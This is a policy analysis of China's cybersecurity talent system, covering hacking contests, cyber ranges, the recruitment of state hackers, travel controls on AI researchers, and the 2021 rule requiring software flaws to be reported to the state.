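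Research at the universities may matter more than the classes. CSET found in 2021 that at least six Chinese universities with past connections to state-backed hacking groups were studying how to combine machine learning with cybersecurity, according to The Record. The groups had often recruited the universities' staff and students. Cary argued that these ties let hackers move research quickly from the lab into operations. That is plausible, although the ties do not prove that hackers used any particular piece of research.

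### The Wuhan base

The largest project is the National Cybersecurity Talent and Innovation Base in Wuhan, a site of about 40 square kilometres where construction began in 2017. It started as a provincial idea, and the central government adopted it. The base has a National Cybersecurity School, whose first class of 1,300 students was due to graduate in 2022, and officials want 2,500 graduates a year. A separate centre trains and certifies people already working in the field. It has room for 6,000 trainees a month, according to CSET's *China's National Cybersecurity Center*.

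CSET calculated that the school and the training centre together could train more than 500,000 people in a decade. Nearly all of them would take short courses, because even if the school met its target, it would produce only 25,000 graduates in that time. The estimate is also based on the buildings' capacity, and actual attendance could be far lower. The size of the site is also misleading, because only about a quarter of it is for the school, the laboratories and their computing facilities. The rest is for companies, which are offered tax breaks to move there.

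Two of the laboratories probably do research for the government, and one of them specialises in attack and defence. A student at the base could therefore study, practise and find a government research job without leaving the campus, though it is unknown how many do.

### Hacking contests

Students get much of their practice in capture-the-flag contests, where teams break into simulated systems to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". In some contests they solve separate puzzles, and in others they attack one another's systems while defending their own.

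*Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, identified 129 Chinese hacking contests since 2004, of which 54 recur. Most of its data came from three websites that list contests, and it left out events that a university ran only for its own students. The ten most popular contests draw more than 100,000 entries a year. The number of people is smaller, because that total includes repeat entries by the same person, which the data could not identify. Where organisers gave only the number of teams, the researchers assumed four members each, and they filled in missing years with averages. The largest contest, the police ministry's Wangding Cup, had more than 35,000 participants in its biggest year according to their data, although elsewhere the report puts the peak above 50,000.

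The state gets too much credit for China's hacking contests. Cary and Benincasa's count suggests that most of the growth came before 2018, when the internet regulator and the MPS issued a notice encouraging ministries to promote the contests, although they write that contests flourished after it. Contests multiplied from 2014, after Chinese teams had done well in Las Vegas and Vancouver, and there have been between about 37 and 56 a year since 2017. Companies such as Baidu and Tencent sponsored events and hired the best players. The 2018 notice did tighten control by reiterating that hackers needed police permission to compete abroad and telling contestants to report the flaws they found to the authorities.

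Government sponsorship of student contests also lets the security services assess the talent. The MPS, the MSS, the PLA and the Ministry of Education each support at least one national contest. An MSS bureau and the Ministry of Education founded the Information Security Ironman Triathlon in 2016, and more than 300 universities took part in 2024. After the first contest, the organisers picked 90 students for a three-month closed training camp, then recommended some of them to companies in an industry association. Under the 2024 rules, semi-finalists were to be added to a national talent database. Cary and Benincasa found few other mentions of the database and say it may never have become operational.

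The police use the Wangding Cup to find recruits for their own talent programme. The researchers found no formal recruitment scheme at the Qiang Wang Cup, which the PLA's Information Engineering University co-hosts, but they think the military probably recruits there too.

The most unusual contest is the Zhujian Cup. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research, first held it at New Year 2024 for 200 students from 29 universities. Entrants had to fill in a political background form and promise secrecy. They also had to promise to help delete any data they took and any back doors they left, which would be unnecessary on an ordinary practice network. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students were attacking a real intelligence target, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. The contest may instead have been a drill on a live Chinese network with its owner's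 consent. The pledge refers to "authorized attack targets", and such a drill would require much the same promises.

### Contests between automated systems

In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which computers looked for flaws in software, fixed those in their own and attacked those in their opponents', all without human help. The winning system, Mayhem, then competed against fourteen human teams. It was ahead of some of them during the first ten hours but finished last. Xu Guibao, an influential Chinese technology official, compared the event to the AI program AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion earlier that year.

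China copied the format of the American contest. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) counted at least seven such Chinese contests since 2017. The first, in Wuhan, attracted 22 teams, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won, beating a finalist from the American contest. The standard was uneven, and one Chinese team reportedly copied code that an American contestant had published.

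An MSS bureau and the Ministry of Education oversaw the first three contests. The PLA's Information Engineering University took a role in 2019, and a laboratory under the PLA's equipment department ran a contest in 2021 in which each team consisted of two people and an automated system. Winners of the official contests received about $50,000, compared with about $250,000 at private ones. Cary argues that companies and universities took part anyway because the Party had made the technology a priority and staying away would have been politically awkward. If he is right, state control worked as intended, since political pressure made up for the small prizes.

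By 2024, Chinese cybersecurity contests regularly included AI, but it was seldom the main event. The Wangding Cup included a contest between automated systems. The security company Qihoo 360 and a partner launched the Matrix Cup that year, with a prize pool of $2.75 million and five events, one of them an AI challenge. More than 90 percent of the money was for finding flaws, and the AI challenge and a conventional capture-the-flag event shared the rest. Students from Tsinghua University ranked near the top in all five events.

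The older systems are a poor guide to what today's models can do. Their lasting value to the state is probably the experience of the people who built them, since someone who has spent a year building a program to find flaws also knows where such programs go wrong.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems practise attack and defence. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022) found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built or were building one, and examined five with ties to the military or the security services. Local officials in Guiyang, in the southwest, started theirs in 2015, though no central plan required it, and Beijing later gave it national status. The range can imitate industrial equipment, so trainees can practise on the kind of computers that run infrastructure.

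Some cyber ranges bring soldiers and civilians together. At a 2021 contest in Chengdu, more than 30 teams spent 32 hours fighting for control of simulated electricity, water and transport networks. Participants in the contest have included the PLA and public utilities, an example of military-civil fusion. Cary warns that Chinese hackers could rehearse attacks on copies of foreign networks. China also has many networks of its own to defend, and a power company would use the same range to learn to protect itself.

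The AI work on these ranges was at an early stage in 2022. Peng Cheng Laboratory in southern China was using a supercomputer to study AI for cybersecurity, with the National University of Defense Technology among its partners. A publication from the Guiyang range mentioned using AI to plan attacks but gave no details. Cary also raised the possibility that records of exercises could serve as training data for AI. They would be the closest hacking equivalent to the police video that helped Chinese facial recognition companies, because they show how skilled people attack and defend, and a private developer could not easily buy them. Training AI on these records would be a real advantage of state control, but so far it is only a possibility.

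The evidence linking ranges to actual operations is firmer. Beijing Integrity Technology, or Integrity Tech, provides the range for at least 26 of the recurring contests that Cary and Benincasa counted. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized control of a network of hijacked devices run by the company, which it linked to the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon. The network had included more than 260,000 devices as of that June. *Simulation Meets Reality*, a 2025 conference talk by Danowski and Benincasa, points out that i-Soon and Sichuan Silence, two other companies that the United States has charged or sanctioned over alleged links to hacking, also sell training on cyber ranges. These companies can teach their trainees what they learn from operations and spot the best ones early.

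### Recruitment into state work

The PLA trains many of its own hackers, and it reorganized its schools in May 2025 to match the new forces. The Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou now concentrates on cryptography and network security and sends most of its graduates to the Cyberspace Force. A new university in Wuhan, with a smaller campus in Chongqing, trains people to run the PLA's own networks for the Information Support Force. Foreign-language teaching moved from Zhengzhou to the National University of Defense Technology.

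Weiss and Green (2025), in *The PLA Goes Back to School*, worked out much of this from online maps, satellite images and videos posted from the campuses. Their method is good at finding buildings, but they acknowledge that the new curricula remain unclear. The split should produce more specialised officers, but it could also separate the hackers from the linguists who read the stolen material.

The ministries recruit less openly. In the best-documented case, a professor at Hainan University ran a hacking group known as APT40 from his office and held contests to find new members and software flaws. Cary and Benincasa also cite a Financial Times report that the MSS bureau in Hainan hired students to translate stolen documents. SentinelOne's *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)* reports that i-Soon, which sold to several state agencies, also held a contest.

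These cases show that contests have led to state hacking, but not how often. Cary and Benincasa did not track what jobs students took, and the services do not publish hiring data. Most contestants probably take ordinary jobs.

### A shortage of millions

Official figures suggest that China has a severe shortage of cybersecurity specialists. A 2022 white paper from a Ministry of Education committee forecast 3.27 million unfilled positions by 2027, but only about 30,000 people a year graduate with training in the field (CGTN's *China's demand for cybersecurity talents to reach 3.27 million by 2027* (2022)). At that rate, universities would need more than a century to fill the gap.

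The forecast covers the whole economy. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that demand is greatest in sectors such as energy, telecoms and finance. Most of the work is routine. In a 2021 study of job advertisements by the security company Qi An Xin, security services and maintenance made up 41.5 percent of openings at government bodies and companies outside the security industry. About half of these employers' openings did not require a bachelor's degree. If a government employed 50,000 hackers and support staff, they would equal 1.5 percent of the forecast shortage. China can therefore have a very large state hacking workforce while thousands of hospitals and factories lack anyone competent to protect their networks.

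The 3.27 million figure also deserves some suspicion, because Integrity Tech, which according to CyberScoop helped write the white paper, sells cybersecurity training and benefits from a large shortage. A 2017 estimate put the shortage at 1.4 million. The forecast presumably measures how many specialists China ought to have, and employers may not have the money to hire them, since government customers were cutting their orders for security products in 2024.

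The shortage may be more serious among top talent. The *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* (translated by CSET, 2023) focuses on practical attack and defence skills because graduates often lack them. Contests are one remedy. In a survey for the 2023 edition, which Cary and Benincasa cite, 63 percent of institutions found contests effective for training, and three-quarters of colleges paid students who did well in them.

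### What fifty to one implies

FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress in January 2024 that Chinese hackers outnumber the bureau's cyber personnel fifty to one. His written testimony, *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024), put the bureau's strength at "over 1,000 cyber personnel", which implies more than 50,000 Chinese hackers.

Wray did not state that total, which depends on which FBI employees he meant. He spoke of assigning all the FBI's cyber agents and analysts to China, and they may be only part of its cyber personnel. If there were 700 agents and analysts, for example, the same 50-to-1 ratio would imply 35,000 Chinese hackers.

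It is even less clear whom he counted on the Chinese side. The obvious candidates are PLA cyber units, MSS and police officers, and contractors. Including the civilian militias that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described could add a great many people who never hack anyone in peacetime. He may also have counted support staff, such as students who translate stolen documents for the MSS, who are part of the effort but not hackers in the usual sense.

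Wray did not give the definition, date or method that a census would need. He used the ratio to argue against cuts to the FBI's budget, while also defending a request for another $63 million. He may still have been right, and he had access to intelligence that the public does not, but people who repeat the figure add no new evidence for it. Lin sensibly argues that the exact ratio matters less than Beijing's ability to run many campaigns at once.

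Other figures show that 50,000 is at least possible, although each counts something different.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 | People hacking for China, as implied by the FBI ratio | Wray |
| About 30,000 a year | Graduates with cybersecurity training | CGTN |
| More than 70,000 a year | Places on short courses at the Wuhan base, at full capacity | CSET |
| More than 100,000 a year | Entries in the ten most popular contests, with repeats | Cary and Benincasa |
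| 3.27 million | Forecast of unfilled cybersecurity jobs in 2027 | Shen |

Fifty thousand people would be fewer than two years' worth of cybersecurity graduates. CSIS describes a talent pipeline of hundreds of thousands, which is larger because it consists of possible recruits.

### Quality and pay

A few people find a large share of the most valuable security flaws, so headcount is a poor measure of hacking power. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* analysed Chinese researchers' submissions to the bug bounty programmes run by Apple, Google and Microsoft. It found that a small group of major contributors worked for the companies that pass the most flaws to the MSS. The departure of a few such people could noticeably weaken the whole system.

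The first of these star hackers emerged before the state's training reforms could have produced them. Tsinghua's Blue Lotus team reached the finals of the best-known American hacking contest in 2013, and another Chinese group, Keen Team, won a contest in Vancouver in 2014. The standard degree was introduced in 2015, and the designated schools followed in 2017. The Tsinghua students' results in 2024 suggest that the reforms may be producing the next generation, although Tsinghua is not one of the eleven designated schools.

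Mass training probably does more for the middle of the workforce, by giving the state a steady supply of competent people for routine parts of an operation. AI could make these people more useful if it helps average hackers do work that once needed an expert, but it could just as well make many of them unnecessary. Lawfare describes China's talent system as more deliberately built than the American one, which grew without central direction. But Cary and Benincasa, who admire the Chinese contests, call it wasteful for one country to have so many national ones.

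The state also has to compete for the people it trains. In 2021 applicants for cybersecurity jobs expected an average of about 14,000 yuan a month, according to Qi An Xin. Security companies offered about 13,400, while government bodies and other employers, which Qi An Xin grouped together, offered about 11,600. These figures are for ordinary jobs, and the gap is probably wider for the best hackers. The slump in the cybersecurity industry since then may have made a stable government job more attractive.

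Weiss and Green write that the PLA's cyber universities compete with private employers that offer better pay, hours and prospects. The PLA tries to compensate with ceremony. Officers have visited some applicants to the new university in Wuhan at home, bringing flowers and cameras, and occasionally a marching band. When people want a private-sector career, it is simpler for the state to buy their work through a contractor.

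## Keeping AI specialists in China and bringing others back

China's security services compete with private employers at home for hackers. American companies and universities also compete for the best AI researchers, so the government uses travel controls to limit how many leave and money to bring more back. The controls may be making the money less effective at persuading researchers to return.

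### From advice to approval

As far as outsiders can tell, the travel controls on private AI companies began as advice. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that experts abroad might reveal the country's progress and that a foreign government might detain executives as bargaining chips. The second fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer at America's request.

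The advice also covered travel to American allies, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month. GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was no formal ban. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based.

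A few weeks later, news outlets reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had taken the passports of key research staff (The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*). The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had decided this. A company has its own reasons to keep valuable engineers away from rival recruiters, so the episode is weak evidence of a state order.

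In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. The report, carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), says that some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not necessarily need approval. Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies in this way. Officials were now extending the restrictions to people at private companies, chosen for their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer.

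Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the rule covers. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the companies and MIIT did not respond to its questions. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but Bloomberg's is still the only original report.

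The case of Manus, an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore, is better documented. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Chinese officials reviewing the sale had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Beijing then blocked the deal. According to Bloomberg's sources, the travel rule for AI staff is not necessarily connected to Manus, although both reflect the same worry about losing technology.

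### The 2026 exit and entry regulations

On 31 July 2026 the State Council published regulations on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September. *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) dates their formal adoption to 22 July. Much of the text covers tourists, visa agents and foreigners who lie on their applications. The most relevant part here is Article 4, which lists three kinds of Chinese citizen whom officials may stop at the border. The table uses the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

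| Who may be stopped | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A person detained for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| A person whose illegal activities abroad endangered national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after checks by an embassy or similar body | Six months to three years from the person's return |
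| A person who broke export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | No limit stated |

The third ground is the one that worries technology companies. Article 4 does not name any industry, although Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the rules specifically target people who work in batteries, rare earths and AI. Article 4 requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not use it to stop someone from leaving China merely because of their job or employer.

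That protects an engineer less than it seems to, because people can easily break technology-trade rules by accident. China's list of restricted exports has included some AI technologies since 2020, and "export" can mean much more than shipping a product. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation abroad or remote access to a computer might count as an export. An engineer who takes a job with a foreign competitor could plausibly run into the same problem. Officials also decide whether there is a danger to security, and the danger only has to be possible.

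Companies face a matching restriction under outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026, which forbid them to transfer banned technology by posting technicians abroad or training people there. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, point out that Article 4 gives the border police a role in enforcing these rules.

The right to appeal a ban is limited. Under Article 6, the department that decides on a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, the legal basis and how to seek redress, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Most bans meant to protect sensitive technology could fit that exception, so an engineer might first learn of the ban at the airport. Article 6 does not name a body that hears appeals. Under general Chinese administrative law, a person challenging a ministry's decision would usually ask the same ministry to reconsider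 it or go to a Party-controlled court.

### How much the regulations changed

Before the new regulations, Beijing could already stop almost any citizen from leaving China. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lets State Council departments bar the exit of citizens who may endanger national security and interests, even if they have broken no rule. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, notes that the new regulations provide a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported on Manus's chief executive, but officials had imposed that ban four months before the regulations existed.

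ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that China's state-run Global Times called the regulations a refinement of existing rules, which is largely right on the narrow legal point. The main additions are an explicit link between technology exports and exit bans, and a notice requirement with a large gap. The link may still change behaviour, because it gives ordinary engineers and their employers a published reason to worry. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" about leaks (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

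The regulations also do not explain the approvals that Bloomberg described. An exit ban is an order against a particular person, whereas an approval rule requires people to get permission before every trip. According to Song and Guan, the regulations create no new system of exit approval. The legal basis may be China's state secrets law, under which people with access to official secrets need permission to go abroad. It is unclear whether someone who develops a commercial chatbot has such access. Officials may equally have given an instruction with no clear legal basis, which people at Alibaba and DeepSeek thought it unwise to question.

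There is no count of AI specialists under exit bans. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. But Chinese courts often use exit bans against people who owe money, so that total is weak evidence of how many technology workers are barred from leaving.

### Families

In late September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the approval rule now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed permission even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the report did not describe a complete ban, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists about the change, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua.

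Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) provides a rare account from outside Bloomberg's reporting. An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told the newspaper that he and other staff with access to secrets had been under exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. His wife and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that some companies had controls before the 2026 news reports and that officials apply the family rule unevenly.

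Article 4 does not mention relatives, so press reports are the only evidence for the family rule. If the rule exists, its purpose is probably to make engineers more likely to return from conferences abroad by keeping their spouses and children in China.

### Paying people to return

China's effort to bring specialists back is older than its effort to keep them. In 2008 the Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered scientists abroad money, laboratories and help with housing to work in China. The plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Its branch for younger scientists typically gave each recruit 500,000 yuan for personal use and 1 million to 3 million yuan for research.

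The plan became notorious in the United States, where prosecutors charged several participants with hiding their Chinese income or affiliations. China stopped publicising it in 2018 but kept recruiting under other names. In August 2023 Reuters reported that a programme called Qiming, overseen by MIIT, had taken over part of the work. Qiming recruited in chips and other sensitive fields, offering signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help buying a home. In 2021 the Natural Science Foundation started a fund for younger scientists on terms similar to those of the plan's old youth branch. China no longer publishes full lists of participants in these programmes, so their results are much harder to judge.

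*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) evaluates the youth branch of the original plan. It compares scientists who accepted an offer with those who turned one down and with similar scientists who stayed abroad. The programme attracted very good scientists but generally not the very best. After moving to China, the recruits published more papers as heads of their own laboratories than their peers abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams.

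This success is consistent with the evidence on state investment, which seems to help most when it supplies something scarce. A young scientist who would have waited years for a laboratory in America could have one immediately in China. But the study covers many sciences, and a university laboratory is less valuable in AI, where much of the leading research needs computing power that only large companies can afford.

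Those companies now do much of the recruiting themselves. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and later made him its chief AI scientist. There is no public evidence that a state programme arranged either move. City governments offer returnees housing subsidies, residence permits and start-up grants, which probably matter more to a postdoctoral researcher than to someone with an offer from Tencent.

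### The K visa

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners with science and technology backgrounds. Unlike most Chinese work visas, it does not require an invitation from an employer. Beijing announced the visa in August, before President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire foreigners. The K visa became available shortly after the fee was imposed.

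The K visa was unpopular in China. Youth unemployment was close to 19 percent, and many people complained online that foreigners would compete for scarce jobs. The government also did not make clear whether visa holders could take ordinary jobs or only do research, exchanges or business.

The visa does little for the people China most wants back, since Chinese citizens abroad do not need a visa to go home. It could help those who have become American or Canadian, because China does not recognise dual nationality and treats them as foreigners. They would also be exempt from Article 4, which applies only to Chinese citizens, although China can also stop foreigners from leaving, for example if they are suspects in a criminal case.

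### Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

The best-known data come from the *Global AI Talent Tracker* by MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The tracker sampled researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. Between those years, the share who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29 to 47 percent, and the share working there rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent.

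A rough estimate from these figures is that the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stay in China or return rose from about 38 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2022. This assumes that everyone working in China also studied there. Some studied elsewhere, so the true shares are a little lower. The increase is large either way, and all of it came before the travel controls of 2025 and 2026.

The tracker covers only one conference, and companies have become more secretive since 2022, so some of the most valuable engineers may not publish at all. America did better in the tracker's more selective sample of authors invited to give talks, employing 57 percent of them in 2022, compared with 12 percent for China.

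DeepSeek's success has relied heavily on people trained in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations could be established, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and another 49 had spent time at an American institution. The study covers one unusual company, whose founder has said he prefers to hire young graduates of Chinese universities. Some of those graduates were presumably taught by professors who had returned from abroad, so earlier recruitment from overseas may have contributed in a way the study could not measure.

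Chinese researchers who have settled in America have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. China's share therefore probably grew mainly because younger researchers never left, or left only to study, and not because established scientists came home in large numbers. Better universities and well-paid jobs at Chinese companies probably explain more of this than recruitment programmes do.

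### American restrictions

The American government has also helped push Chinese scientists towards China. Since 2020 it has refused visas to graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that it says support military-civil fusion. CSET estimated that this would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department investigated many academics under the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and several prominent cases collapsed.

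*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in America. Departures rose by 75 percent after the Justice Department began its China Initiative, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. In the study's survey of about 1,300 Chinese American academics, 61 percent had thought about leaving, though people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. China was also offering better laboratories in those years, so the Initiative cannot account for the whole rise in departures. Even so, it may have done more to bring scientists to China than some of the recruitment programmes the department was investigating.

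The Carnegie figures suggest the effect on leading AI researchers was smaller. More employers compete for these researchers than for most scientists, and American companies have been paying them very large sums.

### Whether exit controls help or hurt

The controls make sense for Beijing because much of what an AI company knows about training a model, including which methods failed and why, is in the heads of a few people. A published model reveals only some of this. If those people join Meta or OpenAI, their new employer gains the knowledge and the Chinese company has to rebuild its team. Other founders probably also learned from the Manus bans that moving a company to Singapore does not put it beyond Beijing's reach.

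However, controls on leaving also give Chinese scientists abroad a reason not to return. A scientist in California considering an offer from Beijing now has to wonder whether she could leave China again if the job disappointed her. The second ground in Article 4 should worry her more than most people, because it concerns conduct abroad and the ban starts when the person returns. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, points to embassies' role in checking such cases. The regulation covers only illegal activities that endanger national security and interests, but Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

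Controls could also make people leave sooner. Officials restrict people who have become important, so an ambitious engineer who wants an international career has reason to leave before they notice her. Bloomberg's report raised the same possibility. Founders have a similar incentive to set up abroad from the start, whereas Manus first built a team in China. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. A Beijing immigration agency told the Globe and Mail that enquiries about New Zealand had spiked, but that could be because New Zealand relaxed its visa rules for wealthy investors.

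The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero thinks restricting skilled workers will hurt China more than its tighter controls on capital. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she told the German broadcaster DW. Her argument is convincing for companies with factories or customers overseas, but less so for an AI laboratory whose staff can do nearly all their work in Hangzhou.

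Isolation from foreign colleagues probably does harm more slowly. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, argues that "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together, stops moving. Li expects the elite to stay mobile while students and mid-career engineers lose their mobility, but China's approval rule falls on the elite first. Chinese researchers can still read foreign papers and talk to their authors online, which limits the damage. But leading American companies now publish much less about how they build their models, which makes informal contact more valuable.

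It is too early to say which effect is larger, because the regulations have been in force for less than three months and nobody has published figures on departures or returns since they began. The controls will probably do little harm while they cover a few hundred people whose careers are in China anyway. The risk of harm grows if officials keep adding names, as Bloomberg's sources say they plan to, because the restrictions would then reach younger people who have not yet decided where to live.

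### AI researchers and hacking

No public evidence shows that the AI specialists under travel restrictions work on cyber operations. Alibaba and DeepSeek develop general models for businesses and the public, and the reported reason for the restrictions is fear of losing technology and sensitive information to the United States. The chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao has access to secrets, so his company may do classified work, but the same chips can be used for weather forecasting or spying. The studies of DeepSeek's authors and of NeurIPS papers did not look for work on hacking.

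The talent programmes are also weak evidence. They recruit in so many sciences that their totals don't show how many recruits have cyber skills, and most of China's known state hackers trained in China. The state has separate controls on people who find software flaws, including limits on attending hacking contests abroad.

The controls are most likely to help state hackers indirectly, by helping Chinese companies build better models. State hackers can use those models, but so can anyone else if they are open-weight. An engineer's unpublished knowledge, such as how to train a model to find software flaws, would give a security ministry a more exclusive advantage. The National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens to help with intelligence work wherever they live, but the ministry can enforce this far more easily against an engineer in Hangzhou than one in California.

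## The duty to report software flaws to the state

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within two days. The requirement is in the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV), which MIIT, the internet regulator and the MPS issued jointly that July. Many foreign analysts believe the RMSV supplies state hackers with flaws to exploit. They have good reason to worry, but the duty is narrower than people often say, and nobody has publicly traced a flaw from a company's report to an intrusion.

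### Who has to report

Article 7 places the two-day duty on providers of network products, the companies that supply the hardware or software. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), an Atlantic Council study, reproduces the full text in machine translation. A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to MIIT within two days, and must also check the flaw and arrange a fix. The report must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, what harm it could do and how widely. If the flaw is in a component from another company, the provider must tell that company immediately. China's Cybersecurity Law had required providers to report flaws to the authorities since 2017 but set no deadline.

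Everyone else has lighter duties. Article 8 requires organisations that run networks, such as banks and hospitals, to check for and fix flaws in their own systems, but does not mention reporting them. Articles 6 and 10 encourage researchers to tell the provider about flaws and report them to any of four state databases, one of which belongs to the MSS.

Article 9 limits what researchers may share. They generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, and they may not release tools for attacking it. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish any flaw. They may never share an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider. For example, a researcher in Chengdu who finds a flaw in Windows has no duty to tell the Chinese government and may tell Microsoft at once, but she may not tell an American security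 company.

Foreign summaries often misstate these rules. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, says the RMSV's two-day deadline also applies to organisations that run networks. Article 8 sets no such deadline, though these organisations may have reporting duties under other laws. SecuritySenses' *The New 2026 China Cybersecurity Law Podcast* claims that, under a law in force since January 2026, Chinese people who find a flaw cannot tell the vendor until the state approves. An amended Cybersecurity Law, adopted in October 2025, took effect in January, but the changes Huanqiu describes concern AI and legal penalties. The RMSV encourages researchers to tell the vendor and exempts such reports from its ban on sharing flaws abroad.

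In practice the state may still learn of most flaws. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), another Atlantic Council report, points out that a researcher's tip to a provider starts the provider's two-day deadline. But the RMSV covers only providers "within the territory" of China, and Scott and colleagues note that it does not explain what this means for a multinational with a Chinese office. They suspect that the vagueness is deliberate, since it lets officials enforce the rules when it suits them. At least some foreign companies comply. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful on a list of industrial equipment makers that submit flaws in their own products to MIIT.

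### From discovery to patch

Suppose that a Chinese researcher finds a flaw in an industrial controller, and that its foreign manufacturer complies with the RMSV.

| Time | What happens | Who now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The researcher tells the manufacturer | Both of them, and any state database the researcher chooses to tell |
| By day 2 | The manufacturer reports the flaw to MIIT | MIIT |
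| At the same time | MIIT's system forwards the report | An MPS centre and the national emergency response centre |
| Soon after, on an unknown date | The emergency centre shares the report with its partners | Partners that include an MSS office |
| Often between day 9 and day 90 | The manufacturer releases a patch and a public notice | Everyone |
| Weeks or years later | The last users install the patch | |

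State hackers could exploit a flaw between the report to MIIT and the patch. That period may be short, since Mandiant, a security company cited by Cary and Del Rosso, found that patches took an average of nine days in 2018 and 2019. But it can also last months, as Google's researchers normally give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. The report to MIIT need not include a working attack, so hackers would have to build one in the time left. Most flaws would not be worth that effort, but a severe one in equipment that power companies use around the world would be.

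The MSS is not on the RMSV's list of automatic recipients, but Cary and Del Rosso used rules and membership lists to trace how reports can reach it. Under Article 7, every report goes to the emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC. The centre runs its own flaw database, whose charter provides for sharing reports with partner organisations that sell or provide security services. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the PLA contractor Beijing Topsec, and a computer centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack and defence.

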